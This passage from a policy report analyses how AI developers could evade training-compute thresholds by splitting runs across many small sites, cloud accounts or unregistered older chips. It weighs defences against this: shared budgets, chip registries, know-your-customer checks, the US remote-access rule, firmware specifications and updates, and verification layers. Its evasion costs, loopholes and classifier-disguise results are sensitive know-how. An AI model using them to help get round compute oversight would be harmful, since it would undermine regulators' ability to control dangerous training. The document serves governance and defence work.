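Researchers call splitting a training run across sites and accounts "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction into small ones that each stay below a reporting limit. Laws such as California's SB 53 already set their thresholds for the whole model, so their wording covers the total compute, but no single chip, site or cloud provider can observe that total.

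### Training over slow links

Slow connections used to make such a split impractical. In ordinary training, groups of chips that share a run average their gradients after every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, the gradient is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A site with 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed needs about 66 seconds to process a batch of a million tokens. Sending the gradient over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take 3.1 hours, so the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

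Low-communication training makes the exchanges both rarer and smaller. Rahman traces the idea to a 2019 paper by Stich on a method called local SGD. Douillard and colleagues developed it into DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. In outline:

1. Every site starts with the same weights *w*.
2. Each site trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
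3. Site *i* subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, *Δᵢ* = *w* − *wᵢ*, sums up everything the site learned in those steps.
4. The sites compress these differences, exchange them and average them. In the simplest form they then update the shared weights with *w* ← *w* − (*η*/*n*) · Σ *Δᵢ*, and the cycle starts again.

If *H* is 50, the site in the example works for 55 minutes between exchanges. One recent project achieved 146-fold compression, which would reduce the 140 gigabytes to about 1 gigabyte. That takes 77 seconds to send, so the site would spend just over a minute an hour on communication.

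Two later versions reduce the waiting further. With Streaming DiLoCo (2025), sites keep training while they synchronize one part of the model at a time. With Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), sites no longer have to keep pace with each other, so a run can continue after losing some sites and can mix different types of chip. An inspector who closed one site would not necessarily stop the run.

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet, achieved the 146-fold compression. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about half the compute at which the draft treaty's ban begins and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. In May 2026, Rahman called it the largest published run of this kind. Its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, and the model matched the quality of Meta's Llama-2-70B with far fewer training tokens. The run is good evidence that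 the method works at that scale, but runs above 10²⁵ FLOP remain untested.

### What a split run would cost

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what larger runs would require. It models a well-funded developer who keeps each site at or below the computing speed of 16 H100s, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second, and hides from a government that is actively looking for such runs.

The developer has up to 740 days. This figure comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

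*T* = 1 / (*g_H* + *g_S* + *g_I*).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. If they are high, a competitor who starts later with better technology will overtake a long run. At current growth rates, the limit on run length is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which extends the limit to about two years. The treaty would therefore make slow, hidden runs more worthwhile.

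Split training wastes some of the compute. The simulator multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor *η*, which combines several losses:

- Synchronizing rarely costs about 2–10% of the compute.
- Compressing the updates costs about 1%.
- Copies that train on different data drift apart, and their average is worse than a single model trained on everything. This is the largest loss in most of the simulated runs, and leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute effective.
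- If a model is too large for one site, several sites have to hold parts of it and exchange intermediate results in compressed form, which reduces quality further.

The result is the compute that a single cluster would need to do the same training. A second factor, *χ*, corrects for model size. Each compute budget has a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a model that is too small on too much data. Multiplying by *χ* gives the compute that a well-balanced run would need to produce an equally good model.

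The table lists the cheapest configurations in the simulation. Dividing Rahman's totals by *η* gives the operations that the chips would actually perform.

| Single-cluster equivalent (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Sites | Operations performed | Operations at each site | Well-balanced run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
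| 10²⁵ (EU) | $31 million | 34 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | $441 million | 625 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

No site in the table reaches 10²⁴ operations, so a device that enforced the draft treaty's ban separately at each site would not stop any of these runs. A stricter local cap would help more. Suppose each site could spend only 10²² operations on training without approval, which is the level at which inspections begin under the treaty. A site with 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would then have to stop after about 18 days, and a developer would need at least 1,000 such sites to perform 10²⁵ operations without approval.

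The last row shows that a raw count can also overstate a model's ability. The chips would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the model would be only as good as one from a well-balanced run of 2.1 × 10²⁵, about a twelfth as much. A regulator who uses compute as a proxy for ability would overrate this model if all the sites reported their counts, and would miss it if each site reported only whether it had exceeded the cap.

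The cost of evading a law also depends on how the law counts compute. Rahman estimates that evading SB 53 would take $3.8 billion of hardware, enough to reach a single-cluster equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP. But SB 53 refers to the operations used to train a model, and the $441 million configuration would already perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ of them. If a court counted every operation, evasion would therefore cost much less than $3.8 billion.

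All these figures leave out buildings, electricity and staff. At the 10²⁵ level, splitting the run costs about three times as much as using one cluster. That makes it unattractive today but affordable for a large company facing a ban.

The simulated cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP depends heavily on connection speed, rising from $31 million at 100 megabits a second to $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Rahman nevertheless rejects caps on internet speed, because a developer could easily buy a faster connection and a cap on everyone would be politically unacceptable. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either, since the data are encrypted and the sites need less than 40 megabits a second, which is within the average American household's upload speed. A faster connection would not get around the limit on outgoing data discussed in the last section, because that limit would sit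 in the guarantee processor.

### How far the simulation reaches

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The formula for *χ* also comes from smaller runs, of up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman does not know whether it makes large split runs look better or worse than they would be.

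The estimates are therefore much firmer for the smaller training runs than for the larger ones. The 10²⁴ case needs only two copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, which is close to what Covenant-72B achieved. The 10²⁶ case depends on thousands of sites and on splitting the model between them. When Rahman used more pessimistic values for a model split into eight parts, the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites fell by 49%.

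Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the developer. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different training tokens, more than anyone has been able to collect from the open web. The simulation also assumes that all sites finish each round at the same time, though Rahman expects existing methods for handling late or failed sites to prevent serious losses.

The time allowed is a bigger problem. A longer run gives investigators more chances to find it, so a developer might prefer to finish quickly. Rahman writes that the configurations would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but this can't be true with the same hardware. If the two sites in the first row need 740 days to reach 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would reach only about 3 × 10²³ in six months. To reach the same total in that time, the developer would need roughly four times as many sites, and probably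 more, because efficiency falls as sites are added.

Other assumptions are cautious. Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than the original simulator assumed, so Rahman had to raise the default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. The simulation also covers only pre-training, the hardest phase to split. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because most of its chips can generate answers without exchanging updates.

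### A limit shared by many chips

One way to enforce a total across sites is to keep a shared counter for each developer. But the developer can still exceed the limit if each site only checks the remaining budget before it starts a job. Suppose a developer has used 9.5 × 10²³ of a 10²⁴ limit, and two cloud providers check the counter at the same moment. Both find 5 × 10²² left, both approve a job of 4 × 10²², and the total reaches 1.03 × 10²⁴.

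Handing out the budget in advance avoids this. An issuing authority gives device *i* an allowance *aᵢ*, and a programmer proves two statements:

*cᵢ* ≤ *aᵢ* for every device, and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ* ≤ *L*.

If each device stays within its allowance and the allowances add up to at most *L*, then total use is at most *L*. Each device can enforce its own allowance without contacting the others during the run, and the authority only has to add up the allowances it has issued.

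This theorem depends on a common identity, because the authority has to know which devices are working on the same model. If developers name their own runs, they can register one run under 34 names and get 34 budgets. If the budget belongs to the owner instead, unrelated projects have to share it, and an owner can still get 34 budgets by setting up 34 companies.

The flexHEG log does not need names, because the logs of two monitored sites merge whenever the sites exchange updates. For 34 sites with 16 chips each, the log would be about 15 kilobytes, compared with a gigabyte for an update.

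A developer would have to send the updates without the log, as if they were ordinary outside data. The updates would be hard to hide from a device that limits unexplained data. In the earlier example, a site receives about a gigabyte of updates every hour but trains on only 0.2 gigabytes of text in that time.

Both designs assume that every chip takes part. Suppose a share *u* of a run's operations takes place on older chips without a guarantee processor, and their updates reach the monitored chips as unexplained data. The monitored chips perform (1 − *u*) of the total, and their devices keep that part below *L*. The whole run can then reach

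*L* / (1 − *u*).

If half the work happens on old chips, the developer can use twice the limit, and if nine-tenths does, ten times the limit. If all the work happens on old chips, the limit doesn't apply. Mixing old and new chips used to be awkward, but Rahman points out that recent methods allow it without degrading the model, so unregistered old hardware can push a run over a threshold without the regulator's knowledge. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones, so developers could exceed a shared limit this way for about that long.

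### Registries and sampling

A chip registry works for old chips too, because it needs no new hardware. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman considers the registry especially effective against split training, because a split run is less efficient and needs more chips in total. It would be stronger if chips could prove their location, since many chips going silent at once would be a warning. Rahman rates the combination highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Some governments are moving in this direction. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

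A registry records who has the chips, but not whether 34 small owners are training one model. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses that question with a scheme in which inspectors choose chips at random and examine their memory snapshots. The paper proves that, under this scheme, a developer can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a forbidden run over more chips for less time each.

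Spreading a training run over more chips leaves the expected number of snapshots the same but scatters them across more chips. Suppose a run needs 1,000 chip-days and each chip takes snapshots at random moments, about every ten days on average. If 100 chips work for ten days, about 63 of them will hold at least one snapshot of the forbidden run. If 1,000 chips work for one day, about 95 will, so an inspector who picks a chip at random from the whole stock is more likely to find evidence.

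Splitting the training makes this slightly worse for the developer, because a split run needs more operations for the same result. But the theorem covers only chips that inspectors can choose and that take snapshots, so chips outside the registry or without the necessary firmware never enter the sample.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that combining such measures with whistleblowers and inspections makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI promotes the draft treaty, and Rahman works there. Rahman is more cautious about states, which can control their own staff and keep inspectors out.

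### One customer behind many accounts

A developer who rents chips only has to hide the connection between its accounts, not any hardware. The proposed defence is for cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make providers responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. The paper notes that shell companies could conceal the real owner, and suggests that providers share information to find customers who spread small purchases across several providers.

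In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues consider a training run split across one provider's sites relatively easy to detect, because the provider has data on all of them. A split across several providers is much harder to detect, because the providers would need a way to compare customers without revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law. Heim and colleagues propose developing a privacy-preserving system for this.

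They also argue that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity to share a large run. This argument is less reassuring than it was in 2024. It assumes that each provider has to host a substantial part of the run, but no site in Rahman's simulation is faster than 16 H100s. Far more companies can rent out that much compute than can supply a tenth of a frontier training run.

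*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2025) is the most direct study of detection. They list the forms structuring could take, derive a detection method from assumptions about what cloud providers can do, and test it against a range of adversary scenarios. They conclude that the method detects these scenarios efficiently.

Rahman and Tajdari note that this result holds only if each provider recognizes training on its own chips. They write that the defence "collapses" if tenants can disguise their work. Their own classifier catches most disguises but recognized only 42.6% of the training that used the hardest one. Suppose a developer uses that disguise on all its accounts for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the providers add up only the work they recognize as training. They would report about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, even if they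 knew that all the accounts belonged to the same company.

Conversely, providers that classified every job perfectly could not add up a training run's compute if they failed to connect the accounts it was split across. A provider can measure a workload, but it has to rely on documents to identify a customer, and chip telemetry cannot confirm those documents.

### The American rule on remote access

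In November 2026, the United States adopted an identity-based rule aimed at export controls rather than training compute. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to companies based in China and certain other countries, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to such companies or their subsidiaries. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.

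The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of speed. It multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores

990 × 16 = 15,840,

and the threshold corresponds to about 757 H100s. This measure removes one ambiguity that troubled other limits on cluster size, because the H100 gets the same score at 8 bits, where it is twice as fast.

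The rule limits how much computing speed a customer can rent, but not the total computation the customer can perform. At the threshold, 757 H100s running at full rated speed perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁵ in about five months. The threshold is 47 times the draft treaty's limit for an unregistered cluster, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low", which it may be for the cloud business.

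Several provisions deal with evasion through intermediaries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers indirect access, and exporters should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. According to WilmerHale, if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. An operator that had no part in importing the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold.

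This makes companies responsible for identifying their customers, which a guarantee processor can't do. The rule also relies on judgements of purpose that no chip could make. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A chip that ranks videos for a social network can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on the customer's honesty and on later checks.

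The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate such services. Congress has not passed the bill. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, but the rule doesn't define the "significant" amount of computing power that triggers the licence requirement.

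The rule addresses splitting by having the bureau add up the computing power that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that pool their computing power, share work and keep copies of the same data to operate "as a unified whole". The links between them can be digital. The definition fits a cloud company that runs several sites as one system, but it is unclear whether it covers low-communication training.

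Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and trains one model on all 1,400. Each operator is below the threshold, and the two data centres share only the customer's software, which exchanges a compressed update every hour. A lawyer could argue that the training run links the data centres, because both hold copies of the same weights and work on one task. Another could argue that they are not linked, because the operators never networked them. Even if they do count as linked, the licence duty depends on what an operator knows, and neither may know that the other exists.

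Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise with the bureau, which accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

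## Testing a specification and changing it after deployment

Within weeks of the American remote-access rule's publication, lawyers found cases where it was unclear how the rule applied. The Commerce Department can settle these by amending the text or judging each case as it arises. A guarantee processor would apply its code to every case immediately, even when the result is wrong. The people who write a chip rule therefore have to find such cases before deployment and have a way to correct the code for the ones they miss.

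### A library of agreed verdicts

The simplest test is a list of example workloads, with verdicts that the people who wrote the rule agree on before they see the code. People have to supply the verdicts because, as *Intent Formalization* explains, only the user knows what a specification was supposed to mean. The paper recommends checking that a specification accepts each correct example and rejects the same example when its result is altered. In one evaluation, such tests found three specifications that expert reviewers had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones they had missed.

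Suppose the rule is that no developer may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP on one model without a licence. Later training and generating private synthetic data count towards the total, but running a finished model does not. The code uses the flexHEG log and blocks any operation that would bring the sum of the log's entries to 10²⁴ FLOP or more. It also admits at most 1 gigabyte of unexplained outside data. None of the developers in the table has a licence.

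| Workload | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP | allows | allows |
| A cluster trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, restarting halfway from saved weights | forbids | stops |
| A company runs a finished model that took 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and serving users takes another 2 × 10²³ | allows | stops |
| Many chips generate text for 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and 90% of this work is on chips that discard all their samples; training on the rest takes 5 × 10²³ | forbids | allows |
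| A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then adds half a gigabyte of LoRA parameters that took 2 × 10²³ on chips without guarantee processors | forbids | allows |
| A developer averages two models, each trained separately with 6 × 10²³ FLOP | no agreed verdict | stops |

The company in the third row would hit the limit after 10²³ FLOP of serving, because the log already contains the model's training compute. With 1,000 H100s at 10% of peak speed, that would take about 12 days. The company could then restart the chips and reload the weights with their certificate, but it would have to do this every 12 days. If the programmer exempted text generation from the count, the service would run without interruption, but the code would also miss more of the synthetic data in the fourth row. The rule's authors have to decide the case of the averaged model, because a programmer can't settle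 what they meant.

Testers can also check the library by putting deliberate errors into the code. If an error stopped the devices from merging their logs, the code would allow the run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the library would reveal the error. But if the code ignored licence expiry dates, all six verdicts would stay the same, so the library also needs workloads with valid and expired licences.

### Properties that lawyers can read

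A library covers only the cases that someone thought of. A proof can cover whole families of cases if it concerns how the verdict should respond to a change in the workload. Software testers call such a condition a metamorphic relation, and *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) mentions a project, TENFORTY, that applies them to tax software. For the compute cap, a lawyer could approve or reject each of these statements without reading any code:

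- More training never turns a forbidden run into a permitted one.
- Spreading the same work over more chips doesn't change the verdict.
- Running a finished model for longer doesn't change the verdict.

The programmer then tries to prove each statement. The flexHEG log satisfies the first as long as the chips stay on, because its entries never decrease. The proof of the second fails because a chip that sends nothing adds nothing to other chips' logs. The proof of the third fails because serving users raises the count. The two failed proofs would reveal gaps listed in the table even if nobody had thought of those workloads.

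Lawyers also need a way to check the specification itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which translates written policies for AI agents into formal rules, numbers each requirement and checks that a formal rule represents it. A translator without access to the original text then puts each formal rule back into plain language, and the system compares the two versions. For a compute cap that relies on each chip's counter, the plain-language version might read, "No chip may perform 10²⁴ operations after it was last switched on, unless it has received a licence." The words "last switched on" would show a lawyer the restart loophole, which is hard to spot in the formula.

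### Searching for runs that break the rule

A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can search for gaps in the specification, but it needs something to compare the specification with. The programmer could describe an idealized cluster in which a single counter adds up every operation performed for a model, then ask the solver for a run in which this counter passes the limit but the total in every device's log stays within it.

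Very small cases are often enough. Suppose the limit is 10 units of compute and there are three chips. Each chip uses 3 units to generate a sample and discards it if it scores below a fixed mark. Only chip A keeps its sample, then uses 5 more units to train on it. The idealized counter shows 14 units, which is over the limit, but A's log shows only 8. This example of the synthetic-data gap from the table is simple enough for negotiators to discuss in a meeting.

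In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in a method that infers computation from power readings. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and those from a second server fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. An operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. Both declarations would match the readings, but half the work would go unreported. They propose rejecting combinations of declarations that account for less work than the readings allow.

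People still have to decide whether a run found by a solver really breaks the rule. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) helps them by comparing several machine-written versions of the same EU legal provision. Where two versions disagree, a language model turns the difference into a concrete legal scenario for a human reader.

### Independent teams

The idealized counter is itself a specification and may contain the same mistake as the code. As a further check, separate teams can formalize the rule and compare their results. Experience with law suggests that they will rarely agree at first. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that when three experienced coders independently formalized the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, none of their rules matched exactly and only about 3% matched in meaning. Such differences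 can have large effects. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites work showing that competing readings of Italy's electoral law would have elected different deputies in 2022.

Agreement between teams is not conclusive either, because the teams can make the same mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a language model 30 times to formalize a short programming task. Eight answers contained the same error and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification. Their method has the model write the specification in two formal languages with different structures, and accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative.

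For a compute cap, one team could describe the rule chip by chip and another model by model, listing the work that went into each model. The second team would probably include the discarded samples, since it would start from the model's history instead of the data a chip receives. Defining terms such as "model" and "training run" in advance would make the two versions more alike, and *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalizing driving law. But a shared definition can also put the same mistake in both versions.

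The teams can save officials' time by asking them only about disputed cases. *Intent Formalization* describes TiCoder, a system that shows users examples on which candidate programs disagree. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study used short programming tasks with known answers, and nobody has shown that the methods work as well on a treaty.

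### How an update reaches the chips

Some gaps will appear only after deployment, and the rule itself will change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of the flexHEG report, propose a basic update process, and Part II gives the technical details. Together they work roughly as follows:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, agrees on new firmware, and each approver signs it with a private key. The manufacturer has already installed the matching public keys in every device.
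2. The operator loads the file, and no internet connection is necessary. The device calculates the file's hash and counts the valid signatures, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates.
3. If enough approvers have signed, the device checks that the version number is high enough. Otherwise, an operator could reinstall an old version, whose signatures are still valid.
4. The device installs the update, which has an expiry date, for example three months later. The device's own clock keeps track of the time.
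5. If no new update arrives before then, the device locks. In later designs it might instead fall back to a permanent set of stricter rules that always allows small computations.
6. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

An update can also change who approves later updates or how many signatures they need. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a fixed range could require fewer signatures than changing the whole system.

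If every approver has to sign, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. The alternative is to require *k* of *n* votes, so that a state can block an update alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. If seven of ten votes are required, a state with three can't block an update, because the other seven are enough to pass it. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs "at least *n* − *k*" votes to block an update, which would wrongly give that state a veto.

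Extensions create a loophole because an approver could publicly sign a stricter update, then secretly extend the old version and use it in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver can't sign two versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

The approvers could also restrict later updates. The easiest restriction to implement is a ratchet, which only lets rules become looser. This protects owners from abuse but prevents the approvers from adding a rule if a new danger appears. A ban on updates that favour particular states would be more useful, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define it precisely. If they are right, the rules for updates would have a specification gap too.

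### What has to be proved again

| What changes | Proofs to redo | Tests and measurements to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, within the range the proof covers | none | library of verdicts |
| What counts as training compute | the specification and every proof that uses it | library, solver searches and legal review |
| Classifier, in the same format | none, if the proof covers every classifier in that format | detection and false-alarm rates |
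| Chip | the code that turns the chip's reports into operation counts | accuracy of the counts, and the classifier's error rates |
| Approvers | the proof that the device accepts only properly signed updates | trial updates |

Thresholds may change often. Barnett, who like Rahman works at MIRI, cites estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, a threshold would be 1.3 to 2.8 times too high by the end of a three-month update period, although a treaty that restricted research should slow algorithmic progress.

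A programmer can prove the cap for every threshold *L* up to some maximum and then change *L* within that range without a new proof. An 80-bit counter can count to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is enough for a cap of 10²⁴. If the approvers raised the cap to 10²⁵, the counter would overflow before reaching it, and the gate would never close. The range in which *L* can be changed with fewer signatures must therefore lie within the range the proof covers.

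Lowering a threshold can make an invariant false as soon as the update takes effect, for example if a run has already used 8 × 10²³ FLOP when the cap falls to 5 × 10²³. As with expired licences, the programmer can instead require the condition to hold before the next operation, which stops the run. Whether to let a run finish if it was legal when it started is a political question. Legislators normally settle such questions in transitional provisions, and a chip rule would need them too.

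A new chip may support a number format that is missing from the device's table of operation costs, or it may report its operations differently. The proof of the cap can stay the same if it refers only to operation counts, but the code that produces those counts needs new proofs and tests. Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study in this kind of connecting layer.

### Public and secret classifiers

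A cap on a count can be public, because knowing the limit doesn't help a developer falsify the count. Publishing a classifier that recognizes training from power or telemetry is riskier, because an adversary who knows the classifier can modify a forbidden workload repeatedly until it passes, as Petrie and Aarne point out. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the disguises designed with access to the classifier were the hardest to detect.

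Secrecy would make this much riskier for a developer that wants to avoid discovery, since any failed attempt might expose it. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep a classifier secret from a state, and some agreements depend on openness. Some parties would also have to accept verdicts from a program they could not inspect, which could, for example, be biased against one country's chips.

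One proposal is to update the classifier regularly and run the new version on old logs. A developer who successfully disguises a workload today would then risk discovery later. This could also ease the conflict between keeping the classifier secret to prevent evasion and letting the parties inspect it. If each device stores a hash of its readings when it records them, the operator can't change them afterwards without detection. The parties could then develop a new classifier, inspect it openly and apply it to last year's logs, because nobody could have tuned last year's workloads to a classifier that did not yet exist. An evader could still guess what a future classifier will measure.

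Storage would not be an obstacle, since nine readings a second at 4 bytes each amount to about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year, or 114 terabytes for 100,000 chips. The larger problem is that honest owners would face new false alarms about work they finished long ago and might no longer be able to explain. Rescanning also can't stop a run in progress and doesn't deter a state that no longer cares about being discovered.

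### What to do with a doubtful verdict

The right response to a doubtful verdict depends on who can best bear the cost of a mistake.

| Response | If the work was lawful | If the work was forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | the owner loses almost nothing | the run continues until someone reads the log |
| Slow the chips to half speed | the owner loses half the output | the run takes twice as long |
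| Send an inspector | the owner loses time and some secrecy | the run continues until the inspector intervenes |
| Block it | the owner loses all the output | the run stops |

Blocking 1,000 H100s for a day costs an honest owner about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. If the chips are doing forbidden training at 40% of peak speed, each day without blocking adds about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP to the run. A run that has used 4 × 10²³ FLOP would need more than 17 more days to reach 10²⁴, so an inspector would have time to visit. If the run had already used 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, only blocking or severely slowing the chips would keep it below 10²⁴. A device could choose between these responses automatically, but only if the FLOP count is reliable and the doubt is about the type of work.

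Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually. The inspecting side first asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It can then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for instance by sampling more chips, and later ask for access to normally confidential information. They reserve a precautionary shutdown for extreme cases. If the evidence remains ambiguous, a partial penalty could deter a developer from combining many small, doubtful violations into a large one.

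An owner can also contest an alarm without revealing the work that triggered it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer produce a small, harmless workload that triggers the same false alarm. Once the parties agree on the verdict, they can add that workload to the library, so each dispute would improve the next version of the rule.

Inspections need legal rights that states will use. According to Scher, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever requested one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a more encouraging precedent, having stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

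### Six layers of outside checks

A chip rule also depends on facts that no guarantee processor can observe, such as whether a developer has unregistered chips in another building. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work happened as described, checking that it follows the rules, accounting for all the computing time in known data centres, and finding hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could cover all four tasks:

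1. Security features built into the chips would record what the chips do. They offer the most detail, but the parties may not trust the manufacturer.
2. Devices on the network connections would compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. FlexHEG belongs here, and its strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
3. Sensors would measure quantities such as power use, and a separate trusted cluster would rerun samples of the declared work.
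4. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations.
5. Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies would search for violations by their usual methods.

Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, so the last three layers could start with relatively little preparation. How well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress.

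These layers would help with some of the failures in the test table. For example, a whistleblower could reveal that a developer trained its LoRA parameters on unmonitored chips. But the proposal covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, so the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ falls below that scale. Baker and colleagues also leave open how to write rules that achieve their purpose. If a specification wrongly permits a run, all six layers could confirm that the developer complied with it.

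### Turning the chips off

Barnett describes two more drastic options for states that stop trusting the monitoring. They could give each other full access to information about what their chips are running or, as a last resort, power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Governments might need to take these steps even if nobody has defeated the monitoring, because strong enough suspicion could undermine an agreement.

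The rule "These chips have no power" is much easier to specify and check than a rule about training because it doesn't require defining a model or deciding how to count its compute. But it also forbids all lawful work on the chips. At $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 H100s would cost $4.8 million a day in lost computing, and users of the models running on them would lose service. Inspectors would also have to find all the chips.

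A shutdown could give the parties time to repair a faulty specification. Barnett considers subverted monitoring reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could prove that its owner had deleted every copy. A shutdown therefore has to come before such a model exists, when the evidence that the monitoring has failed may still be ambiguous.
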